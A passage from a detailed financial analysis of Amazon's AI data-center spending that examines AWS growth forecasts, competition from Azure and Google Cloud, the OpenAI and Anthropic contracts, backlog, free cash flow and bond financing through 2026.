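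The growth forecast is specific enough to test, unlike most of the April letter. AWS's sales for the first three quarters of 2026 were $125.8 billion. If AWS also grows by 40% in the fourth quarter, its sales for the year will be about $176 billion. Growth of exactly 40% a year would then bring sales to $246 billion in 2027 and $344 billion in 2028, 2.7 times the 2025 total. In 2028 alone, sales would rise by nearly $100 billion, more than three quarters of AWS's total sales in 2025.

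AI would have to supply a large part of this. If AI brings in 15% of AWS's revenue for 2026, or $26 billion, and the rest grows by 20% a year, AI revenue would have to reach about $129 billion in 2028, five times as much. If the rest grew by 30% a year, AI revenue would have to reach $91 billion, 3.5 times as much. Either could happen, since the AI revenue run rate rose by two thirds in a single quarter, but both require demand to grow well beyond its present size.

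The trillion-dollar forecast is much looser, because the two ends of its range imply very different growth rates. Starting from $344 billion in 2028, AWS would need to grow by 43% a year to pass $1 trillion in 2031, but by only 14% a year to do so in 2036. The first rate would be extraordinary by historical standards, while the second would be slower than AWS's growth in 2025.

The forecast also depends on construction. If revenue per gigawatt stays the same, AWS must double its power capacity about every two years to grow 40% a year. The existing target roughly covers this through the end of 2027. For 2028, AWS will need to build even faster or earn more from each gigawatt. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked in July whether Amazon could begin to slow its spending on data centers in 2027, and Jassy gave no sign that it would.

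### Microsoft and Google

Strong demand for computing does not mean that customers prefer AWS, whose two biggest competitors are growing faster. Revenue from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, grew 48% to $33.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the first quarter for which Microsoft disclosed Azure's revenue (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% to $30.7 billion (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). The table's growth rates for a year earlier come from Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022*.

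| | Growth, Q3 2025 | Growth, Q3 2026 | Revenue, Q3 2026 ($ billions) | Added in a year ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 20% | 39% | 46.0 | 13.0 |
| Azure | 40% | 48% | 33.2 | 10.8 |
| Google Cloud | 34% | 103% | 30.7 | 15.6 |

In February, Jassy played down his competitors' growth rates by pointing out that AWS was adding more revenue than they were. By the third quarter, Google was adding $2.6 billion more than AWS from a base less than half the size. AWS's share of the three companies' combined cloud revenue fell from about 47% to 42% in a year.

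Google's figure is not quite comparable because it includes sales of complete systems built on TPUs, its own AI chips, which were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth. Google is paid once for each system it sells, whereas AWS rents out its machines and collects revenue for years. Haranas does not say how much these sales brought in, so it is unclear whether Google would still be ahead without them.

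When every supplier is short of capacity, the one that grows fastest may just be the one that got the most equipment running, so growth rates alone are not evidence that customers are turning away from AWS. Microsoft attributed part of Azure's acceleration to its engineers getting more work out of existing machines. The shortage also weakens Jassy's claim that companies are "choosing AWS for AI", since customers who cannot get enough computing will take it wherever it is available. Their preferences will be clearer once they can get as much as they want from all three suppliers.

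## How firm the customer commitments are

Jassy cites customers' promises to pay for much of the new capacity as evidence that Amazon is not spending "on a hunch." Some of these promises are more binding than others, and roughly 40% of AWS's backlog comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, two AI labs in which Amazon is a large investor.

### From talks to revenue

A large sale of cloud capacity can go through four stages:

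- Talks, in which either side can usually still walk away.
- A commitment, which may be a binding contract or a looser promise.
- Backlog, which includes only signed contracts and, in Amazon's published figure, only those with an original term of more than a year.
- Revenue, which Amazon records as it delivers the service.

In his letter, Jassy says AWS "already" has customer commitments for "a substantial portion" of its 2026 capex. That wording should exclude deals still under negotiation, but his examples include some unfinished agreements. The commitments are also distinct from revenue, much of which he expects in 2027 and 2028.

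The meaning of commitments "for" capex is also unclear, since customers pay to use capacity, not to build it. The phrase probably means that customers have reserved a large share of the capacity under construction, but those reservations wouldn't necessarily cover its cost. For example, a customer could reserve a server for three years, and Amazon would then have to find another user for the remaining two or three years of the server's life.

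The timing also weakens Jassy's account a little. Amazon announced OpenAI's $100 billion commitment, the only one Jassy names, three weeks after the spending plan. It announced a similar commitment from Anthropic on April 20, eleven days after his letter. Amazon probably knew in early February that both deals were likely, but it seems to have set the size of the plan while still negotiating the two largest commitments behind it.

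### The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements

OpenAI has committed a total of $138 billion to AWS in two steps. On November 3, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement covering hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips. AWS aimed to have all the capacity in place by the end of 2026. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the two companies were expanding the agreement by $100 billion over eight years. The expansion includes about two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips.

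Amazon agreed at the same time to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and paid $15 billion of it in the first quarter of 2026. Under the terms in its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), Amazon can invest the other $35 billion at any time, but must do so once OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States. The obligation ends if Amazon has not invested the full amount by December 31, 2028. According to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*, a trade blog post based on GeekWire's reporting, the public version of the contract leaves out the milestones, and the $35 billion commitment also ends if the two companies end their agreement to develop products together.

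Anthropic committed on April 20, 2026, to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. In return it gets up to five gigawatts of capacity, including nearly one gigawatt by the end of 2026. The agreement covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, Graviton processors, and an option to buy later chips. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in October, gives a firmer figure of at least $110 billion through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as AWS delivers it.

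Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic. In April it added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, which it described as "tied to certain commercial milestones". The quarterly report shows that these are mostly milestones for Amazon to meet, not Anthropic. None of the $20 billion was available at first, and Anthropic can draw on it as Amazon delivers computing capacity. In return, Amazon receives convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), or ordinary shares if Anthropic has gone public.

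Dividing each commitment by its length gives these yearly averages:

| Agreement | Announced | Amount ($ billions) | Years | Average per year ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, original | November 2025 | 38 | 7 | 5.4 |
| OpenAI, expansion | February 2026 | 100 | 8 | 12.5 |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | At least 110 | 10 | 11.0 |
| Total | | At least 248 | | 28.9 |

The total is larger than Amazon's capital plan for 2026, but the yearly average is only 14% of the $200 billion, or 21% of the $136 billion that AWS would get if its share of spending stayed at the 2025 level. Payments in the first years will probably be below average because the capacity arrives gradually, in OpenAI's case mostly after 2026.

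This comparison is too harsh on Amazon because the company pays for a server once and rents it out for years. A more useful measure is how much capital spending the commitments would justify. In 2025, AWS added $96.5 billion of property and equipment and 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity, or about $25 billion per gigawatt. At that cost, OpenAI's two gigawatts would require about $50 billion, more than a third of AWS's likely share of the 2026 plan. AWS will spread that spending over several years, and the cost per gigawatt is a rough estimate, but Jassy's claim of a "substantial portion" is at least plausible.

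Anthropic's minimum commitment of $11 billion a year almost certainly doesn't pay for all five gigawatts in the headline figure. OpenAI's expansion works out at $6.25 billion per gigawatt per year, and at that price Anthropic's minimum would pay for about 1.8 gigawatts. The real prices probably differ because the two contracts cover different mixes of chips, but Anthropic's price would have to be just over a third of OpenAI's for the minimum to pay for all five. If AWS builds the full amount, it will be relying on Anthropic to spend far more than it has promised.

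Both labs' contracts also include obligations related to the performance of AWS's chips, so they bind Amazon as well as the customers. Amazon does not disclose what happens if the chips underperform. This matters most for Trainium4, which was about 18 months from broad availability when Jassy wrote his letter.

### The backlog

AWS's backlog almost tripled in a year:

| End of | Backlog ($ billions) | Change in the quarter ($ billions) | Large agreements announced around then |
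|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 200 | – | – |
| December 2025 | 244 | +44 | OpenAI, $38 billion |
| March 2026 | 364 | +120 | OpenAI, $100 billion |
| June 2026 | 496 | +132 | Anthropic, at least $110 billion |
| September 2026 | 578 | +82 | Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and others, amounts not given |

The figure for September 2025 comes from MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), in which Jassy said it left out several unannounced deals from October. Together, those deals were worth more than everything AWS signed in the third quarter, and they probably included OpenAI's. The March figure comes from Amazon's quarterly report and leaves out Anthropic's April agreement. *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027* (Chen, 2026) gives the June figure, and *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) gives the one for September.

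If Amazon counted the three lab contracts in full, they added $248 billion to the backlog between September 2025 and June 2026, or 84% of its $296 billion net growth. Other customers signed more than the remaining $48 billion, because the backlog also shrinks as AWS delivers service under older contracts. Still, the growth that Jassy cites as a sign of broad demand came largely from two buyers, at least until the summer. The $82 billion added in the third quarter may have come from a wider mix of customers, though OpenAI was again among those that signed new agreements.

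The backlog leaves out short contracts and pay-as-you-go use, so in that respect it understates AWS's future sales. A company that has run its systems on AWS for ten years, and will probably do so for ten more, may add nothing to the backlog.

The timing of the commitments is also less certain than Jassy's word "predictable" implies. In March, AWS's long-term contracts had an average of 5.5 years left. Spread evenly over that period, the $364 billion would come to about $66 billion a year, or 44% of AWS's run rate at the time. If the average was still 5.5 years in September, the $578 billion would come to $105 billion a year, or 57% of the run rate. Anthropic's ten-year contract has probably lengthened the average, which would reduce the yearly amount. Amazon also warns that the timing of the revenue depends on how much customers use, and that delivery can run past a contract's original end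 date. A customer might therefore honor its contract and still bring in less revenue in 2027 and 2028 than Amazon expects.

### Whether the labs can pay

OpenAI and Anthropic account for up to 43% of the September backlog. The exact share depends on how much of OpenAI's first contract AWS has already delivered and on the size of OpenAI's newest agreement, which Amazon has not disclosed. Critics of Jassy's argument often object that these customers lose money, so their commitments are less firm than an established company's. This objection is much stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

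According to accounts leaked to the press, which capefearadvisors summarizes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025. Its two AWS contracts average $17.9 billion a year, more than its 2025 revenue. OpenAI can pay that only if it keeps growing quickly or keeps raising money. It has done both so far, and its reported run rate in April 2026 was more than double its 2025 revenue, but it also has other suppliers to pay.

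Anthropic's official losses are larger but less meaningful, because they are mostly on paper. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that $34 billion of its $42 billion loss in 2025 was an accounting charge. Anthropic lost another $80 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because its convertible notes rose in value along with the company. Leaving out such items and stock-based pay, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) finds an operating profit of $1.6 billion. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the same six months, and it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Those holdings would cover its minimum payments to AWS for all ten years if AWS were its only supplier.

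Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's total commitments to AWS and other cloud suppliers at a minimum of $475 billion, and at up to $750 billion including chip leases. Even spread over ten years, $475 billion would be $47.5 billion a year, about twice the rate at which Anthropic was spending on computing in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's own customers can mostly cut their spending or leave at short notice. In June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, around 2% of what it had promised its cloud suppliers. AWS's contract with Anthropic is firm, but Anthropic's ability to honor it depends on sales that customers have mostly not committed to.

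The best reply is that those sales have grown quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about two and a half times the first quarter's. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it reached $16.8 billion in the third, a yearly pace of $67 billion. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that existing customers, who are free to leave, were spending at least 40% more than a year earlier. Quarterly growth did slow, from almost 150% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and Anthropic expects it to keep falling. But at its current revenue, Anthropic could pay AWS's $11 billion minimum fairly easily. The danger is that revenue stalls or falls while payments to all its suppliers keep rising.

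Without the two labs' contracts, Amazon's September backlog would still be at least $330 billion, assuming OpenAI's newest agreement is not very large. That is more than the whole backlog a year earlier and over two and a half times AWS's 2025 sales. Amazon lists new third-quarter agreements with Salesforce, Verizon, the drug maker Novo and NATO, among others. In April, it had named the U.S. Army, Southwest Airlines and U.S. Bank. These lists show that AWS has many customers, but they don't include amounts, so it is unclear how much of the backlog those customers account for. The $330 billion is the best evidence of a broad customer base, though Meta may account for a good deal of it.

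### Money that goes in a circle

Another objection is that Amazon is paying its customers to buy from it. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reports that Amazon funds Anthropic, which spends the money on Amazon's infrastructure, and that Amazon's deal with OpenAI has the same structure. Critics call this circular financing and worry that it makes demand look stronger than it is, since a customer spending its supplier's money may buy more than it would with its own.

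Amazon's financing is most closely tied to AWS revenue in Anthropic's $20 billion facility. When AWS delivers capacity, Anthropic owes more rent and also gains access to more of Amazon's cash. The full $20 billion would pay Anthropic's minimum AWS bill for almost two years. Amazon's $50 billion would cover OpenAI's average AWS bill for about 2.8 years. In both cases, AWS would report revenue and profit, while Amazon as a whole would mostly have exchanged cash for shares.

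Amazon's investments in the labs could reach $83 billion, with $50 billion in OpenAI and $33 billion in Anthropic. The labs have committed to spend at least $248 billion on AWS. Even if they spent all of Amazon's money on AWS, about two thirds of the payments would have to come from other sources.

Anthropic clearly has other sources of money. As of the latest Amazon quarterly report that EconoTimes cites, Amazon had invested $18 billion, about an eighth of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised in all. Anthropic also had its own cash and positive cash flow, so it could probably have signed the same contract without Amazon's latest investment. OpenAI depends more on investors. Amazon's first $15 billion equaled almost nine months of OpenAI's 2025 operating loss, so it is harder to argue that Amazon's money made no difference to what OpenAI could promise.

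Amazon also passes money to Anthropic from customers who buy Claude on Bedrock, which makes Anthropic's commitments look firmer. Cloud marketplaces such as Bedrock brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. When an insurer pays for Claude on Bedrock and Anthropic uses the money to rent Trainium chips, the money passes through Amazon twice, but it comes from an outside customer who wanted the service. The arrangement is sustainable as long as such customers keep paying.

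Amazon's investments have distorted its reported profit much more than its revenue. *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) points out that Amazon's second-quarter profit included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from Anthropic. That is nearly twice Amazon's operating income in the following quarter. The Anthropic gain arose because new investors paid more for Anthropic's shares, so Amazon had to record a higher value for the shares it held. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in the first quarter. By the end of March, Amazon valued its $8 billion investment at about $74 billion, based on a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's valuation had since risen to $965 billion.

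These gains may well be real, but they don't show whether AWS's data centers earn a good return, and they provide no cash to build new ones until Amazon sells the shares. Operating income excludes them, so it is the better measure for testing Jassy's argument. The stake also increases Amazon's exposure to its largest customers, since Amazon would lose both the revenue and the value of the shares if Anthropic collapsed.

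### If OpenAI could not pay

Suppose OpenAI runs out of money at the end of 2028, after AWS has installed the full two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. The $100 billion contract would have about five years left. At the average rate of $12.5 billion a year, OpenAI would still owe $62.5 billion for service that AWS had not delivered. Amazon would remove that amount from its backlog and probably recover little of it in bankruptcy. The lost $12.5 billion a year would equal about 7% of AWS's run rate in September 2026, and less than 4% of its 2028 sales if Jassy's growth forecast proves right.

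How much of this AWS could recover depends on why OpenAI failed. If OpenAI lost its customers to a rival while demand for AI stayed strong, the rival would need more computing, and AWS could rent out the capacity again. If that took six months and the new customer paid 20% less, AWS would lose about $17.5 billion of revenue over the five years. The loss might have been smaller in late 2026, given how far ahead other customers were booking.

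OpenAI could also fail because companies in general were spending less on AI or because prices for AI services had collapsed, and other labs would then be cutting back too. If half the capacity stood empty and the rest rented for half the original price, AWS would lose about $47 billion. The main weakness of the argument that AWS can simply resell the capacity is that a customer is likely to default at a time when demand for used capacity is also weak.

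The capacity in OpenAI's first contract uses Nvidia's chips, which most AI software already runs on, so AWS could offer it to almost anyone. A customer moving to Trainium may have to adapt its software first. Amazon names several smaller users of Trainium, including Uber, Pinterest and the robotics company NEURA, but few companies could take two gigawatts. The most obvious candidate is Anthropic, which already uses Trainium on a very large scale. Renting the capacity to Anthropic would solve the immediate problem but make AWS even more dependent on a single lab.

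Amazon would also have expensive equipment on its books. At $25 billion per gigawatt, the two gigawatts would have cost about $50 billion. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data center's cost, or $40 billion here. If the equipment was a year old on average and Amazon was depreciating it over five years, $32 billion would still be on the books. Amazon might have to write off much of that in a weak market. The other $10 billion, for buildings and power connections, would be safer because AWS could install different machines in the same buildings.

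Finally, Amazon would lose most or all of its investment in OpenAI. That investment would be the original $15 billion, plus any gains Amazon had recorded on it, if OpenAI had neither met its milestones nor gone public and Amazon had not chosen to invest more. It would be $50 billion if either event had triggered the second payment. Before any default, Amazon would also face an awkward choice about whether to invest the remaining $35 billion early, which could keep OpenAI paying its AWS bills with Amazon's own money for about two more years.

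AWS could absorb any of these losses from OpenAI alone. A slump in AI spending that hit both OpenAI and Anthropic would be more serious. It would put an average of $28.9 billion of yearly revenue at risk, about 16% of AWS's September run rate, while also reducing the value of Amazon's much larger stake in Anthropic.

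## Why cash flow falls before the revenue arrives

Even if every customer honors its contract, Amazon has to pay for new capacity before it can charge anyone for using it. This is Jassy's fifth claim, and he uses it to explain why free cash flow was falling while the business was doing well. The delay can produce a large deficit whether the investment is excellent or poor, so Amazon's cash flow so far is weak evidence of whether the plan is good.

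### From land to the first bill

To build a data center, Amazon first secures land and electricity, then puts up the building, and finally installs chips, servers and networking equipment. In his letter, Jassy says AWS typically pays for these things 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers, "depending on the component". He doesn't give a figure for each component, but Amazon presumably pays for the land and the power connection earliest, and for the chips, which go in last, probably close to six months before billing starts.

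The average delay is probably shorter than the middle of that range, because most of the money is spent on equipment. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost, according to the estimate used earlier for OpenAI's two gigawatts. If Amazon pays for the equipment 6 months ahead and for everything else 24 months ahead, the average delay is just under 10 months.

Once billing starts, Amazon recovers its spending gradually through customers' monthly payments, over the five or six years that a server lasts and the decades that a building lasts. But free cash flow falls by the full price of a server in the quarter when Amazon pays for it.

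Amazon can delay the cash outflow a little by paying suppliers after delivery. In the twelve months to June 2026, the value of property and equipment that it had received but not yet paid for rose by $29.3 billion, according to its second-quarter results. It still has to pay those bills in later quarters, so the delay doesn't reduce the total outflow.

### An invented example

Suppose every $100 a company spends on equipment brings in $40 a year after running costs. The money arrives for five years, starting one year after the purchase. These figures are invented, but they describe a very good investment, since each $100 brings in $200 in total.

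If the company spends $100 every year, it eventually has five years' worth of equipment in service. It then receives $200 a year and has free cash flow of $100 a year.

Now suppose its spending grows by 20% a year and has reached $100 this year. It spent $83 last year, $69 the year before, and less in each earlier year. The older equipment brings in about $120 this year, so free cash flow is about +$20. If spending instead grows by 60% a year to reach the same $100, it was only $63 last year and $39 the year before. The older equipment is just as good, but there is less of it, so it brings in about $60 and free cash flow is about −$40.

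Free cash flow is zero when spending grows by about 28.6% a year. This is also the investment's internal rate of return, which is the yearly interest rate at which the company could borrow the full cost, repay it from the receipts and end up with exactly nothing. The two numbers match because the same equation produces both:

40/(1+g) + 40/(1+g)² + 40/(1+g)³ + 40/(1+g)⁴ + 40/(1+g)⁵ = 100

Each term is this year's receipt from an earlier, smaller purchase if g is the growth rate, or a future receipt discounted for the wait if g is the interest rate. So to grow faster than the investment's internal rate of return, a company needs money beyond what the investment brings in.

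Negative free cash flow during fast growth is therefore not evidence that an investment is good or bad. Suppose the equipment brought in only $25 a year, for an internal rate of return of about 8%. With spending growing by 60%, free cash flow would be about −$62. But the original equipment, which brings in $40 a year, would also give −$62 if the receipts started after two years instead of one, and its internal rate of return would still be about 20%. An outsider who saw only the company's spending and free cash flow could not tell the two investments apart.

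Positive free cash flow can also be misleading. If the equipment brought in $18 a year, the company would get back only $90 of each $100 it spent. But if it were cutting its spending by 20% a year, it would still report free cash flow of about $85 for each $100 spent, because it would be collecting cash from larger purchases made in earlier years.

The difference between good and bad investments shows up when spending stops growing. Here is the original equipment again, for a company that starts from nothing, raises its spending by 60% a year for two years and then holds it steady:

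| Year | Spending | Receipts | Free cash flow | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 160 | 40 | −120 | −220 |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | −152 | −372 |
| 4 | 256 | 206 | −50 | −422 |
| 5 | 256 | 309 | +53 | −369 |
| 6 | 256 | 411 | +155 | −214 |
| 7 | 256 | 474 | +218 | +4 |
| 8 | 256 | 512 | +256 | +260 |

Free cash flow is lowest in the last year of spending growth and turns positive two years later. The company doesn't recover all its money until year 7, and before that it needs $422 from savings or lenders, more than four times what it spent in the first year. If it had kept raising its spending by 60% a year, it would never have recovered the money, even though each purchase returned twice its cost.

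### Amazon's figures

Amazon's free cash flow was $38.2 billion in 2024 and has fallen in every quarterly report since:

| Quarter | Net capex in the quarter | Operating cash flow, 12 months | Net capex, 12 months | Free cash flow, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 24.3 | 113.9 | 88.0 | 25.9 |
| Q2 2025 | 31.4 | 121.1 | 103.0 | 18.2 |
| Q3 2025 | 34.2 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| Q4 2025 | 38.5 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
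| Q1 2026 | 43.2 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
| Q2 2026 | 53.1 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 |
| Q3 2026 | 75.9 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

Figures are in billions of dollars, and capex is net of equipment sales and supplier incentives. Most figures come from Amazon's reports. The third-quarter 2025 figure is from CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025), and the latest is from 陆 (2026), *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街*, a Chinese news report on the October earnings call.

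Free cash flow fell because capex rose by more than the cash from operations. In the year to September 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion, 29% more than in the year before, while capex grew by 82%. In the invented example, capex growth that fast would give free cash flow of about −$54 for each $100 of spending, even though the investment is very good. Amazon's was −$20. But much of Amazon's cash comes from its stores, advertising and older data centers, so the smaller shortfall doesn't mean that its investment is better than the invented one.

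Amazon reports free cash flow over twelve months because its business is seasonal, with a lot of cash arriving in the holiday quarter. The total for the twelve months through the third quarter of 2026 was −$42.4 billion. This obscures how quickly free cash flow fell in 2026, because it includes about +$16 billion from the last quarter of 2025. Free cash flow was about −$17 billion in the first quarter of 2026, −$8 billion in the second and −$33 billion in the third.

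The drop of almost $35 billion between the June and September figures probably overstates how much Amazon's finances worsened over the summer. Its unpaid bills had grown so large by June that some of the third quarter's capex may have paid for equipment that arrived earlier. If Amazon had paid for everything on delivery, free cash flow for the year to June would have been about −$37 billion instead of −$7.6 billion.

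The timing of Prime Day had a smaller effect. Amazon held the sale in July in 2025 but moved it to the second quarter in most large countries in 2026, so the year to June 2026 included two Prime Days and the year to September only one. Amazon estimates that the shift lowers third-quarter sales growth by about 4 percentage points, or some $7 billion of sales.

Other hyperscalers are in a similar position. D'Innocenzio reports that Alphabet also used up more cash in the third quarter, when its purchases of property and equipment topped $51 billion. Amazon spent about 50% more than Alphabet.

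### The end of 2026 and the outlook for 2027

In October, Amazon still expected to spend about $220 billion in 2026. It had spent $172 billion, net, in the first nine months, which leaves about $48 billion for the fourth quarter. To meet that estimate, capex would have to fall by more than a third from the third quarter's level. This is possible if third-quarter spending included a lot of overdue bills. Otherwise, Amazon will probably exceed its estimate.

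Free cash flow for 2026 depends heavily on fourth-quarter capex. Operations brought in about $54 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. If they bring in 20% more in the same quarter of 2026, roughly the third quarter's growth rate, free cash flow for the year will be about −$41 billion with capex of $48 billion, and about −$69 billion if capex stays at $76 billion.

Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, told analysts in October that capital spending would rise significantly in 2027, according to 陆, but he gave no amount. On the same assumptions, operations will bring in about $179 billion in cash in 2026. If that grows another 29% in 2027 and capex rises by 20% to $264 billion, free cash flow will be about −$33 billion. If capex rises by 40%, it will be about −$77 billion. To break even with the 20% increase, Amazon would need 47% more cash from operations than in 2026.

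In the April letter, Jassy writes that cash flow is "challenged" until the first new capacity is earning money and revenue is growing faster than capex. Amazon is doing well on the first condition, since AWS sells its capacity as soon as it installs it. Amazon could meet the second in 2027, because Jassy projects growth of over 40% for AWS, and capex may grow by less than that. Even then, free cash flow would not return above zero at once, because capex starts from a much higher level than operating cash flow, and only part of each dollar of revenue is left after running costs.

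A more serious problem with using the cash cycle as a defense is that Jassy can attribute any deficit to growth as long as spending keeps growing this fast, and he may be right. The invented company's results only became informative once its spending leveled off. Each increase in Amazon's plan therefore delays evidence of whether the earlier spending was worthwhile, while putting more money at stake. Shareholders can watch AWS's sales and profit in the meantime, but free cash flow will not help them much before 2028 unless Amazon slows its spending.

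### The first AWS build-out

Jassy answers that Amazon went through the same cycle when AWS first grew quickly, "and liked the results". AWS now earns most of Amazon's operating income, so that investment paid off.

However, Jassy gives no cash flow figures for that period. He doesn't say how far free cash flow fell, whether it went below zero, or how many years it took to recover. A shareholder would need to know this to judge whether the present deficit is normal.

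Amazon's borrowing gives a rough idea of the difference in scale. The list of its debts at the end of 2025, which edgar.tools' *Debt* reproduces from the annual report, includes notes from a $6.0 billion issue in 2014. The next issue listed, $17.0 billion in 2017, probably had little to do with AWS, because Amazon bought the grocery chain Whole Foods that year. In 2026, Amazon sold about $108 billion of bonds.

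This comparison is less damaging to Jassy than it looks. Amazon borrowed $6.0 billion in 2014, more than AWS's $4.6 billion in revenue that year, while its 2026 borrowing will be about 60% of AWS's yearly revenue. But Amazon was mainly a retailer in 2014, and presumably some of the borrowing was for warehouses.

The two build-outs also differ in ways that matter more than size. The present spending is safer in one respect, because customers have promised much more in advance than they had the first time, when AWS sold mostly to start-ups and many people doubted that large companies would ever use the cloud. But AWS was then buying general-purpose servers that it could rent to almost anyone. Now it is buying many specialized AI chips, while three rivals of similar size build the same kind of capacity. Amazon's managers were right to accept a cash squeeze the first time, but that is weak evidence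 that they will be right again.

### How Amazon pays for the gap

In April, Jassy wrote that Amazon was willing to put up with weak cash flow. By October, 鲍 reports, he was also saying on the earnings call that Amazon could afford it. Amazon's accounts mostly support him, but they show that the company depends on lenders to keep building at this speed.

Free cash flow excludes acquisitions and stakes in other companies, which have been a large part of Amazon's spending. In the first half of 2026, Amazon's operations generated $71.4 billion in cash, $24.9 billion less than the $96.3 billion it spent on net capex. Amazon spent another $39.8 billion on acquisitions and stakes, at least half of it on OpenAI and Anthropic. Including those deals, the shortfall was nearly $65 billion, and Amazon raised $67 billion of new long-term debt.

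Amazon had $123 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of 2025 and about the same amount at the end of June. Its long-term debt almost doubled over those six months, from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion. In effect, Amazon borrowed to cover the whole gap instead of drawing on its savings.

Its main bond sales since late 2025 look like this:

| Date | Sale | Value in $ billions | Fixed interest rates | Average fixed rate |
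|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $15 billion | 15 | 3.90% to 5.55% | 4.7% |
| March 2026 | $37 billion | 37 | 3.85% to 6.05% | 5.0% |
| March 2026 | €14.5 billion | About 17 | 2.80% to 4.85% | 3.7% |
| June 2026 | C$14 billion | About 10 | 3.40% to 5.00% | 4.3% |
| July 2026 | $25 billion | 25 | 4.60% to 6.25% | 5.4% |
| September 2026 | £4.25 billion | 5.8 | – | – |
| December 2026 | $13 billion, convertible | 13 | 0.75% | 0.75% |

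Davis Polk's *Amazon.com $15 billion notes offering* gives the rates for the first sale, and the law firm also published the terms of the $37 billion, €14.5 billion, C$14 billion and $25 billion sales. The averages weight each rate by the amount borrowed at it. *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale* (Sunil, 2026) gives the size of the September issue. The listed sales total about $123 billion. The list isn't quite complete, because Amazon's second-quarter accounts show $13.6 billion of new long-term debt, a few billion more than the Canadian sale raised.

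Lenders were eager to buy Amazon's bonds in the spring. MUFG's *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026) calls the two March sales together the largest corporate bond financing ever. Stanciuc's *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale* (2026) reports that the June sale was the largest ever in Canadian dollars, breaking a record Alphabet had set a month earlier.

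The hyperscalers are borrowing in so many currencies partly because they need so much money. In Treasury & Risk's *Amazon Issuing Nearly $50 Billion in Bonds* (2026), Zachary Griffiths of the research firm CreditSights says they have to "tap every investor base" they can to pay for their plans. By September, investors were showing slight signs of fatigue. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN)’s Debut Sterling Bond Sale Prices Bigger* (2026), citing Reuters, reports weaker demand for Amazon's sterling bonds than for Alphabet's.

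Borrowing also became more expensive. Amazon paid 4.65% on ten-year dollar notes in November 2025, 4.875% in March and 5.3% in July. The rate on its thirty-year notes rose from 5.45% to 6.1%. Three-year rates rose by about as much, which suggests that interest rates were rising in general. Lenders who doubted Amazon's long-term prospects would have raised the thirty-year rate more than the three-year rate. Comparing the notes with government bonds sold on the same days would show whether this explanation is right.

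### The December convertible

Lenders accept a rate of only 0.75% on the latest issue because the notes are convertible. They can exchange the notes for Amazon shares instead of taking repayment in cash, and they stand to gain if the shares rise far enough. According to Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026), the exchange price is about $341 a share, 30% above the closing price on December 1. If lenders exchanged all the notes, Amazon would owe them about 38 million shares, less than 0.4% of its total shares.

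To limit even that, Amazon is spending $1.39 billion on a capped call, a hedge that pays out if the shares rise above the exchange price, up to a limit. After the hedge and fees, Amazon keeps about $11.6 billion and has to repay $13 billion in January 2030 if the shares stay below $341. That works out at about 4.6% a year, the same rate Amazon paid on ordinary three-year notes in July. The convertible was therefore not cheap, but it brought in a different group of lenders and keeps the yearly interest payments low.

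### How long Amazon can wait

Amazon can easily afford the interest. At the rates in the table, the new debt costs about $5 billion a year, excluding the sterling bonds, while operating income for the twelve months to September was $104 billion. Including the bonds sold since June, long-term debt is roughly $173 billion. That is about one year of operating cash flow, up from about half a year's worth at the end of 2025.

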